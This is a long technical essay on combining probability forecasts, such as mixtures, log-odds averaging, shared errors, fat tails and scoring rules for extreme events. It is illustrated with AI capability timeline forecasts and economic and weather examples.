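A mixture, or linear pool, keeps both forecasts. Suppose each model gives an 80% chance that the result will be within a factor of 1.25 of its central forecast. The slow model's 80% range is then 3.9 to 6.2 hours, and the fast model's is 9.6 to 15 hours. An equally weighted mixture has a peak in each range and only 10% of its probability in the gap between them, where all three one-year averages fall.

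The choice of pooling method matters most for large outcomes. The mixture gives a 43% chance of at least 10 hours after a year. Quantile averaging on the log scale gives a single peak at 7.7 hours and a 6.5% chance of at least 10. It therefore puts the fast model's central forecast, 12 hours, in the tail of the pooled forecast, even though that model has half the weight.

### Scores that cannot pass 100%

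Unlike time horizons, benchmark scores have an upper limit. If one model forecasts a score of 90% and another forecasts 99%, the forecasts differ by only nine points, but the first implies ten times as many mistakes. The plain average, 94.5%, implies an error rate of 5.5%, which is proportionally much closer to the first forecast's 10% than to the second's 1%. Averaging the log odds (2.20 and 4.60) gives a score of 96.8%, with an error rate of 3.2%, about a third of the first forecast's and three times the second's.

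The log-odds scale also keeps extrapolated scores between 0% and 100%. If a score rises from 60% to 85% in a year, adding another 25 points for the next year would give 110%, while adding the same change in log odds gives 95.5%. Kwa uses this scale for the share of research that AI can do, partly because, as that share nears 100%, each step of progress should automate a roughly constant fraction of the remaining work.

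The scale also matters for low scores. A score that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled, so the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. Benjamin Todd admits in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that he didn't fully grasp this at first. In odds, going from 2% to 4% is a 2.0-fold rise and going from 10% to 20% is a 2.3-fold rise, but going from 10% to 12% is only a 1.2-fold rise.

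All this is about how to average two predicted scores. But if the forecasts come from rival theories of what will happen, a mixture of them is still better than any single average.

### Forecasts placed between two trends

Todd's forecasts are an example of averaging rival theories. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI would keep progressing at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to its earlier pace. Todd often placed forecasts halfway between the two trends, but progress followed the faster one. In August 2025, for instance, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

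There were serious arguments for a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. If Todd considered the two trends about equally likely, a mixture would have kept half of the probability near the faster one, though it wouldn't have shown which side was right.

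Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026 and describes it in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The record 50% time horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth looked faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40.

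On METR's older set of tasks, the time horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024. If that trend continued for a year, the horizon would reach about 51 hours, but Cotra gave less than a 20% chance to a horizon that long. A month later, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra raised the end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours.

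### Where judgment enters

People can add their judgment to a model by choosing its inputs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple example based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If U is the uplift now, U* is the uplift that an automated coder would give, and U − 1 doubles every d months, the wait is:

months until automated coder = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

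Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, chose U = 2, U* = 20 and a doubling time d of five months. The wait is then 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months from August 2026, which gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would give November 2027. Kokotajlo used five months partly out of deference to two other researchers who thought growth was slower, and this moved the date back by half a year.

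People can also decide how much weight each model gets. In the same update, three forecasters estimated the arrival of the automated coder from time horizons, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. Each of them chose weights, with uplift getting the most, and the project combined the results in a weighted mixture. They then adjusted the output for things the model might have missed. Brendan Halstead, for example, cut the probability by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the probability by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives their final dates:

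| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters' 10% dates are within five months of each other, but their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. The late tail depends on how much each forecaster distrusts the model, and no data set can yet show how much distrust is justified.

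The last way to combine models with expert judgment is to pool model outputs with survey answers. One of the 2022 tournament's teams, quoted by Hadshar, summarised how the philanthropy executive Holden Karnofsky had done this for transformative AI. The probabilities of its arrival by 2100 were 70% from experts, 80% from Cotra's model and 20% from "semi-informative priors", which estimate the chance of success from the history of other ambitious research efforts. A simple average would be 57%, but Karnofsky's own forecast was about 67%. If Karnofsky gave the first two sources equal weight, the third had a weight of about 15%.

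Epoch AI's 2023 review of the timelines literature was a more formal attempt. It covered both models and judgmental forecasts, and weighted them by how much Epoch's staff trusted each one. When Epoch's David Atkinson added a forecast by the group Samotsvety, he also pooled the individual forecasts behind it again. He fitted a gamma curve to each one, as AI Impacts does, but combined the curves using the geometric mean of odds.

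| AGI by | Samotsvety's pooled forecast | Atkinson's recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 31% | 28% |
| 2050 | 63% | 59% |
| 2100 | 81% | 89% |

The differences look small, but the chance of no AGI by 2100 falls from 19% to 11%. The gamma curves may cause part of that fall, because they can't represent a belief that AGI will never arrive. The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest.

### The AI Futures Project's update of November 2026

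Forecasts that combine models with judgment can change quickly. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, it had moved up to November 2027.

On 5 November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. Its main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had.

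This was a tail outcome for the forecasters' own model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. The forecasters responded by trying several simpler models alongside the full one. The milestone was the "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers.

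| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | late 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method discards every simulated run that conflicts with the new estimate and forecasts from the rest. This is a sound way to update if the model's structure is right. But the new estimate was so unlikely under the model that the remaining runs have unusual parameter values, which may also mean that the equations are wrong. Lifland and colleagues explored why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

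All of the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

The project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so anyone pooling it with forecasts that don't assume this has to adjust it first. If someone gives the researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 under that assumption, and a 25% chance to a slowdown that would prevent its arrival that year, the unconditional probability is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%.

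### Sources that share their evidence

Agreement between methods can make a forecast look well supported. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues noted that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models had all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They called these methods independent and concluded that the agreement strengthened the signal, but added that all of them have significant limitations. In August, the AI Futures Project was likewise somewhat encouraged that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates.

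The same forecasters chose the parameters for all three methods, and all three used the same projections of computing power, although revenue measures something different from a coding test. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing its inputs.

Model-based forecasts and expert judgment are often linked in the wider field. The research group Convergence Analysis separates model-based predictions from judgment-based ones, but notes that models may inform the judgments. It also warns of information cascades, in which people adopt the views of others and later observers mistake the agreement for new evidence.

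| Forecast | Some of what it draws on |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament | Cotra, Karnofsky, Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey |
| Kwa's simple model | the AI Futures Project's model and guesses from other timeline models |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | METR's time horizons, Anthropic's staff surveys, revenue and colleagues' opinions |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic and Anthropic's own figures |

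One tournament team argued that, without strong arguments to the contrary, it might be wise to defer somewhat to Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus forecast. That may well be good advice for an individual forecaster, but anyone who then averages the team's forecast with Cotra's and Metaculus's counts some of the same evidence twice.

Before pooling forecasts, an analyst can trace each one back to its inputs and see how much it changes when an input is removed. Sarma and colleagues also recommend bringing in people who use other methods, such as econometricians and historians of technology, and having outsiders test the influential models. These people could still read the same METR reports, so they would help most by using other data.

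According to Zvi, many people reconsidered their timelines in response to METR's report on Anthropic, including the AI Futures Project, Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If it is 1.3-fold, these forecasts may all be too early for the same reason, and averaging them won't correct the error.

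## Whether averaging helps or hurts when the outcome is extreme

Averaging can't remove an error that every forecaster shares. But under the usual scoring rules, the arithmetic mean of the forecasts never scores worse than a randomly chosen forecaster would on average, even when the outcome is one they all thought unlikely. Some other pooling rules lack this guarantee, and even the arithmetic mean can score much worse than the best forecaster.

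### Why the mean never loses to the average individual

When an event happens, the log penalty for a forecast q is −ln q. This penalty falls steeply at low probabilities and flattens out towards 100%, so it is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Two people who forecast 10% and 50% get penalties of 2.30 and 0.69, an average of 1.50, while their mean forecast of 30% gets 1.20. The average penalty is higher because it lies on the straight line between the two people's points, and the mean forecast's penalty lies on the curve below that line.

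By Jensen's inequality, the same is true of any convex penalty f and any number of forecasters:

f(mean of the forecasts) ≤ mean of f(each forecast)

A smooth function is convex if its second derivative is never negative. For a forecast probability q, the Brier score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, and both have a second derivative of 2. The corresponding log penalties, −ln q and −ln(1 − q), have second derivatives of 1/q² and 1/(1 − q)². All of these are positive, so the penalties are convex, and the mean forecast's penalty can't exceed the average of the individual forecasts' penalties, whether or not the event happens.

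The proof doesn't require the forecasters to be calibrated, independent or even well informed. Manski (2010), in *When Consensus Choice Dominates Individualism*, applies the same inequality to group decisions. If payoffs are concave (their curve bends downward), a group gains more in total when everyone takes the group's mean choice than when each person acts on their own, and this holds "in all states of nature".

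For the Brier score, one can calculate exactly how much averaging gains. Let m be the mean of the forecasts pᵢ, and let y be the outcome, 1 or 0:

(m − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²

Each forecaster's error, pᵢ − y, equals (pᵢ − m) + (m − y), where pᵢ is the forecast, m is the mean forecast and y is the outcome. When we square this and average over the forecasters, the cross terms cancel because the gaps pᵢ − m add up to zero. This leaves the variance of the forecasts plus the squared error of the mean forecast, so the crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance.

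The five people who gave an AI a 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40% chance of passing a test made forecasts with a variance of 0.0221. Averaging the forecasts gives a Brier score that is lower than the mean of their individual scores by that same amount, whether or not the AI passes. The score falls from 0.7686 to 0.7465 if the AI passes, and from 0.0406 to 0.0185 if it fails. Averaging therefore helps even when the unlikely event, a pass, happens, but it removes only 3% of the error in that case, compared with 54% when the AI fails.

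This doesn't mean an organizer should look for disagreement for its own sake. Adding an absurd forecast increases the spread, but it can increase the average individual error by more.

### Scoring the five forecasters

The table scores the four pooled forecasts obtained earlier from these five people, with the average individual for comparison.

| Forecast | Log penalty if it happens | Log penalty if not | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if not |
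|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, 13.6% | 2.00 | 0.146 | 0.746 | 0.0185 |
| Geometric mean of odds, 6.6% | 2.71 | 0.069 | 0.872 | 0.0044 |
| Average individual | 2.81 | 0.163 | 0.769 | 0.0406 |
| Median, 5% | 3.00 | 0.051 | 0.903 | 0.0025 |
| Extremized, 1.9% | 3.99 | 0.019 | 0.963 | 0.0003 |

If the event happens, the median and the extremized forecast get higher log penalties than the individuals' average. The median doesn't depend on how far the two highest forecasts are above 5%, and extremizing moves the pooled forecast further from the outcome. If the event doesn't happen, the order of the four rules reverses, and all four get lower penalties than the individuals' average, which comes mostly from the person who said 40%.

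The geometric mean of odds scores better than individual forecasters do on average under the log penalty, but it can score worse under the Brier score. In terms of the log odds L, the log penalty is ln(1 + e^(−L)) if the event happens and ln(1 + e^L) if it doesn't. Both are convex in L, so Jensen's inequality applies to averages of log odds too. The Brier score isn't convex in L, because it levels off near 1 as a wrong forecast gets more extreme. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) shows that each proper scoring rule has a matching way to pool forecasts, which is the linear pool for the Brier score and the logarithmic pool for the log penalty.

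Someone choosing a rule in advance has to weigh both outcomes by their chances. Compared with leaving the geometric mean at 6.6%, extremizing it to 1.9% adds 1.27 to the log penalty if the event happens and saves 0.050 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p, extremizing pays only if:

1.27 × p < 0.050 × (1 − p)

This requires p to be below about 3.8%, or below 4.2% by Brier score. Extremizing therefore helps only if the event is a good deal less likely than the pooled forecast implies.

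Of the four rules, the extremized forecast has the lowest expected log penalty if the true chance is below 3.2%. The median is best from 3.2% to 5.8%, the geometric mean of odds from 5.8% to 9.7%, and the arithmetic mean above 9.7%. The arithmetic mean scores well when the event happens, but if the true chance is 5%, its expected penalty is 0.239, compared with 0.199 for the median.

### How far behind the best forecaster

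If the AI passes the test, the person who said 40% gets a log penalty of 0.92. Any average of the forecasts gets a larger penalty, because it is below the highest forecast. Whether the AI passes or fails, the average always scores worse than the forecast closest to the outcome.

The arithmetic mean's log penalty can exceed the best forecaster's by at most ln n, because the mean of n forecasts is never less than 1/n of any one of them. That limit is 1.61 for five forecasters and 4.61 for a hundred. In the example the gap is 1.08. The geometric mean of odds has no such limit. If the lowest of the five forecasters had said one in a million instead of 1%, the geometric mean's penalty would have risen from 2.71 to 4.50, but the arithmetic mean's only from 2.00 to 2.01.

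The same protection applies to whole distributions. The two forecasters described earlier have normal distributions centered on the start of 2030 and the start of 2034, each with a standard deviation of one year. The table gives log penalties based on the probability density at the date the AI passes.

| AI passes at the start of | Average individual | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
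| 2032 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 2036 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 8.9 |

Quantile averaging is much better for the date in the middle. For the late date, which the first forecaster had practically ruled out, the linear pool does almost as well as the second forecaster, whose penalty is 2.9.

When people forecast a quantity, such as growth or a date, the average can beat every individual, but it seldom does. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) analyzes almost 10,000 forecasting experiments built from a survey of economists run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The crowd beat all of its members in fewer than 2% of them. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) uses the same survey and reports average errors of about 20% for the crowd, 15% for the winner of each contest and 31% for a standard statistical method. The winner is a hard standard to meet, since nobody knows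 who it will be until the result is in. (Whether the people who call extremes correctly can do it again is a separate question.)

### When everyone errs in the same direction

Averaging helps most when forecasters err on opposite sides of the truth, because their errors partly cancel. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, by Larrick and Soll (2006), calls this bracketing. For example, if two people forecast a milestone for 2030 and 2034, their average is 2032, and their forecasts bracket the truth if the milestone arrives between those years.

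| Milestone arrives | Average individual error | Error of the average | Average individual squared error | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 2 years | 1 year | 5 | 1 |
| 2027 | 5 years | 5 years | 29 | 25 |

If the milestone arrives in 2033, between the two forecasts, averaging them halves the error in years. If it arrives in 2027, before both forecasts, averaging doesn't reduce the error in years at all. Averaging lowers the squared error by 4 in both cases, which is the variance of the two forecasts. That reduction is 80% of the squared error if the milestone arrives in 2033 and 14% if it arrives in 2027.

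In Larrick and Soll's experiments, people often expected the average of two estimates to be only as accurate as a typical single estimate. This mistake was less common when the estimates frequently fell on opposite sides of the true value, or when it was easy to see that they did. But the same belief would be correct for an outcome earlier or later than anyone forecast, at least if the error is measured in years.

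Forecasts of a yes-or-no event can never fall on both sides of the outcome, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and every forecast lies in between. If the AI passes the test, the five forecasts are too low by an average of 86.4 percentage points, and their mean is too low by the same amount. Averaging lowers the penalty only because the Brier score and the log penalty rise more than proportionally with the size of the miss.

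Forecasts of quantities can bracket the truth, but Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, say that this rarely happens in practice, because forecasters use overlapping information and similar methods. The correlation between their errors measures how much this matters. If every forecaster has the same mean squared error σ², and any two forecasters' errors have correlation r, then for n forecasters:

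mean squared error of the average = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

To see why, square the sum of n errors. The result contains n squared errors, which average σ² each, and n(n − 1) products of two different people's errors, which average rσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the formula. As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, but the first stays the same.

| Error correlation | 1 forecaster | 5 forecasters | 20 forecasters | No limit |
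|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 60% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 84% | 81% | 80% |

With a correlation of 0.8, an unlimited crowd is only as accurate as 1.25 forecasters with independent errors would be.

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, estimate a similar correlation for US growth forecasts made since 1968, using the Philadelphia survey. Their estimates are 0.80 to 0.84 for growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead the economists were forecasting. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first five forecasters. They also prove that when some forecasters are more accurate or more alike than others, the formula still holds on average across all possible groups of n people, provided σ² and r are suitable averages.

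Weather models provide a cleaner test of the formula. In a calibrated ensemble (a set of model runs that differ from each other as much as they differ from the real weather), half of each run's squared error comes from the difference between the real weather and the forecast mean. All the runs share this half, so r is 0.5. By the formula, a single run's typical error should then be 1.34 times that of a nine-run average. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports ratios between 1.33 and 1.35 for five-day forecasts from a machine-learning model of the atmosphere.

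The formula gives an average over many questions, so it doesn't show how little combining forecasts helps on the surprising ones. Suppose σ² is 1 and r is 0.8, so the shared part of the error has a variance of 0.8 and the part specific to each person has a variance of 0.2.

| Shared error on the question | Expected squared error, one forecaster | Average of five | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.04 | 80% |
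| Two standard deviations | 3.40 | 3.24 | 5% |
| All questions together | 1.00 | 0.84 | 16% |

When the outcome surprises everyone, nearly all of the error is shared, and averaging five forecasts removes only a twentieth of it.

### Shocks that nobody could predict

Forecasters can share a large error without having copied each other or made the same mistake. Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, splits each outcome into a part that is predictable from all the available information and an unpredictable shock. Individual forecasts may scatter evenly around the best possible forecast, but a large shock will still leave all of them on the same side of the outcome, which resembles herding in hindsight.

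Elliott also shows that better weights do little to reduce the shared error. In one simulation, the private part of the error had a variance of 1 for one forecaster and 5 for each of two others, so the best weights were 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%. When the shared shock had a standard deviation of 1, equal weights gave a mean squared error 26% higher than weights estimated from past data. With a standard deviation of 3, the error was only 2% higher. At 4 and above, equal weights did slightly better, because the small gain from better weights no longer made up for the errors in estimating them.

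Forecasters of AI can also share an error that somebody could have avoided, such as extending the same slow trend. Elliott's result doesn't cover that case, since someone who used a different trend could have added useful information. It is hard to tell from a single surprise whether the error was avoidable.

### Heatwaves and recessions

Averaging can also remove an extreme outcome that some of the forecasts predicted. *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (2025) describes a hot day on which a few runs of a weather model predicted an area of 34°C, but the average of all the runs did not. Correcting the forecasts with a neural network made the warm region larger, but the average was still too cool. Reporting the share of runs that reach 34°C would preserve the warning as a low probability of extreme heat.

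Economists' recession forecasts provide a much larger test. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They used the "consensus", the average of private forecasters' growth forecasts for each country. They defined a recession as a year in which output fell, and counted it as missed if the consensus predicted positive growth.

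| Date of the forecast | Recessions missed, out of 153 | Average overestimate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 5.85 points |
| October of the year before | 139 | 4.82 points |
| April of the same year | 69 | 2.01 points |
| October of the same year | 35 | 0.41 points |

Some of the many misses in the first row are what one should expect from an average. Recessions occurred in 12% of the cases. Economists who correctly gave every country a 12% chance of recession every year would never predict negative growth, and would miss all 153 recessions. The consensus rarely raised false alarms. In April of the year before, it predicted recessions in only 8 of the 1,153 cases where none occurred.

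The forecasts in the later rows are harder to excuse, because by October of a recession year most of the year is over, yet the consensus still predicted positive growth in 35 cases. An and colleagues also found that forecasters revised their numbers gradually, with one cut tending to follow another, so they were slow to use the news they had. They were slow to use good news too, and in boom years even the December forecasts were about 1.5 points too low.

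Averaging the consensus with the International Monetary Fund's own forecasts would have left almost all of the error, because the two sets of forecasts were nearly identical throughout. In forecasts made in April of the year before each recession, the Fund missed 147 of the 153 recessions and the consensus missed 148.

Forecasters can give a more useful warning if they state probabilities. If a growth forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 2 points, output has a 31% chance of falling even though the mean is positive. The Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index* averages economists' probabilities that US output will fall in the next quarter. It stood at 32% in February 2001, so a fall in output was far from a tail outcome in the pooled forecast. A recession began that March. This is one favorable example, though the index often rises shortly before recessions.

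### When a few errors are enormous

The shared-error formula assumes that squared errors have a finite average. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that the errors of experts' single-number forecasts can be so fat-tailed that their average never settles, because very large errors keep turning up. Adding experts then makes the average forecast worse. When experts give probability distributions instead, adding experts improves the panel's calibration.

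*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) sets out much of the evidence, covering 40 panels in which 698 experts made 10,189 forecasts of quantities in their own fields. Cooke divides each error by the true value, so a score of 1 means that the forecast was off by 100%. The average score keeps jumping upwards as more forecasts are included. On one question, a panel's averaged forecast was wrong by about eight orders of magnitude. The true value was very small, which inflates this kind of score, so Cooke repeated the calculation without true values below 0.1 and found that the average score still kept growing.

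The standard example of such errors is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails. Its density is:

f(x) = 1 / (π(1 + x²))

If forecast errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution, half are smaller than 1 in absolute value, but 6.3% are larger than 10. If they follow a normal distribution with half of the errors below 1, about one in 65 billion is larger than 10.

The average of n independent standard Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single error, so averaging a hundred such forecasts is no more accurate than using one. Averaging divides each person's error by a hundred, but a larger group is more likely to include a very large error. The chance that one person's error exceeds 100 is 0.64%. The chance that at least one of a hundred people has an error above 10,000 is also about 0.64%, and that error alone would move the average by more than 100.

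Averaging does harm when errors have even fatter tails. If the chance of an error larger than x falls only as fast as 1/√x, the average of n errors is typically about n times as large as a single error. The absolute error of the mean forecast still can't exceed the average absolute error of the panel's members, because absolute error is convex. But each added expert may have an error so large that it raises both.

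Cooke's data don't show this harm very clearly. Larger panels tended to have larger errors, but the correlation was weak, and different panels answered different questions. The advantage of pooling distributions is much clearer. For the 49 studies in Cooke's earlier comparison of pooling rules, the average scores were:

| Single-number forecast | Average error, as a multiple of the true value |
|---|---|
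| Average of the experts' medians | 1,472 |
| Median of the linear pool, equal weights | 3.8 |
| Median of the linear pool, performance weights | 2.2 |

The linear pool does better because it averages probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Suppose four experts give medians of 10, 20, 30 and 40, a fifth gives 100 million, and all five are fairly confident. The average of their medians is about 20 million. In the linear pool, the fifth expert contributes only a fifth of the probability, so the pool's median stays around 30. The pool also gives up to a 20% chance of a value near 100 million, in case the fifth expert is right.

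The median of the experts' medians would also have been 30. If Cauchy errors are independent and centered on the truth, the median does get closer to the truth as the number of forecasters grows, and with about 100 forecasters its typical error is only 0.16. But Cooke finds that experts' medians fall on the same side of the true value much more often than they would by chance, and taking the median can't correct an error that most of the experts share.

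Errors in human forecasts may usually be less extreme than Cauchy errors. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* examines over 169,000 estimates and forecasts from 73 data sets, and finds that individuals' distances from the consensus have fat tails. Most of the fitted curves lie between a normal distribution and one slightly more fat-tailed than the double exponential. If errors followed a double exponential and half were below 1, about one in 1,000 would be above 10. With tails like these, averages settle as more forecasts are added. The study proposes averaging the mean and the median. However, it measures disagreement between people, while Cooke measures distance from the truth, so a group that agrees closely but is badly wrong would look extreme only in Cooke's data.

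Fat tails also change how to interpret disagreement. Bordley (2026), building on Cooke's finding, shows that the correct combination of several forecasts with Cauchy errors can have more than one peak. Suppose one forecast is the start of 2030 and another is the start of 2034, their errors are independent, each has a 50% chance of being off by less than a year, and nothing else is known about the date. If the errors were normal, the most likely date would be the start of 2032. If they are Cauchy, the four-year gap suggests that one forecast is far off and the other is about right. The combined distribution then peaks a few months after the start of 2030 and again a few months before the start of 2034, and the start of 2032 is the least likely date between the peaks.

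## How to score forecasts of rare and extreme outcomes

Choosing between pooling rules requires scores from many questions, including those where nothing unusual happened. But after a surprise, people tend to look only at the surprise and at who predicted it. The press credited economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis with unusual foresight. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists to prison for not warning the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, though the supreme court later acquitted them. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict one every time.

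### Why the extremist wins on extremes

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a signal, which a good forecaster can know in advance, and unpredictable noise. Their variances are 1/3 and 2/3, so the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. A perfect forecaster knows the signal and issues a normal distribution centered on it with variance 2/3. An unconditional forecaster issues the standard normal distribution every time. An extremist issues the perfect forecaster's distribution shifted up by 2.5.

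| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, largest 5% | Log penalty, all outcomes | Log penalty, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

Over all 10,000 outcomes, the extremist scores by far the worst of the three, but on the largest 5% it scores best. On average, two-thirds of a large outcome is noise, so when the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's central estimate averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low. The extremist's averages 3.17, only 1.17 too high. The extremist's advantage on large outcomes shrinks as the signal gets stronger, and with a strong enough signal the perfect forecaster scores best on those too.

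Giving surprises extra weight causes a similar problem. Suppose an organizer counts a question ten times if the event happens and once if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 5% then gets the best expected score by stating 34%, which is 10 × 5/(10 × 5 + 95). If only the events that happen count, the best answer is always 100%. Such a score isn't proper, because it doesn't reward people for stating what they believe. Organizers can safely select questions by the forecast instead, for example by taking every event to which someone gave less than 5% and counting how many happened.

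### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

There is an honest way to emphasize the tail. It starts from the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which grades a whole distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the probability the forecast gives to values of at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. At each threshold z, the squared term is the Brier score for whether the outcome will be at most z. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds, and a lower score is better.

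The threshold-weighted version multiplies each term by a weight that depends on the threshold and not on the outcome:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

A benchmark's organizer might care only about thresholds between 80% and 90%, and give those a weight of 1 and all others 0. A cautious forecaster gives a 10% chance of a score above 90%, an alarmist gives a 90% chance, and both put the remaining probability below 80%. If AI scores 60%, the cautious forecaster's penalty is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 and the alarmist's is 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. If AI scores 95%, the penalties swap. Ordinary results still count, so the alarmist has the lower average penalty only if high scores are common.

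In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, weighting only the thresholds above 1.64 gives scores of 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist, which ranks them correctly again. The organizer has to fix the weights before the outcomes are known, because choosing the threshold after a surprise would again be selecting by outcome. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) extends the idea to single-number forecasts.

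The reason to use scores that give the tail more weight is that one cares more about errors there. Such scores don't necessarily get more information out of the same data. Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores could tell a correct normal forecast from a wrong one with fatter tails. For extreme thresholds, the ordinary log penalty did so more often than the weighted scores. The difference between two forecasts' total log penalties is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no test is more powerful than one based on that ratio when one of the two forecasts is exactly right.

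### How many questions a rare event needs

If an event's true chance is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% is too low by a factor of ten. But its expected Brier score is only 0.00008 worse per question than that of a 1% forecast, and its expected log penalty is 0.014 worse. The chance of seeing no events in n independent questions like this is 0.99ⁿ, so it takes about 229 questions to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one.

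With so few events, the choice of score can determine which of the two forecasters ranks higher. The table shows which one is ahead after 229 questions.

| Events that happen | Chance of this | Better log penalty | Better Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | the 0.1% forecaster | the 0.1% forecaster |
| One | 23% | the 1% forecaster | the 0.1% forecaster |
| Two or more | 67% | the 1% forecaster | the 1% forecaster |

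The worse forecaster therefore has a 10% chance of winning under the log penalty and a 33% chance under the Brier score. But the log penalty isn't always better. If the true chance were 0.1%, a single event would put the wrong forecaster ahead under the log penalty, and there would be a 20% chance of that. Under the Brier score it would take two events, which has a chance of about 2%.

The expected Brier penalty for an error depends only on the absolute gap between the forecast and the true probability, so forecasting 0.1% when the truth is 1% adds the same penalty as forecasting 1% when the truth is 0.1%. The log score penalizes the underestimate about twice as much as the overestimate. Someone who worries more about missed catastrophes than about false alarms has a reason to prefer the log score.

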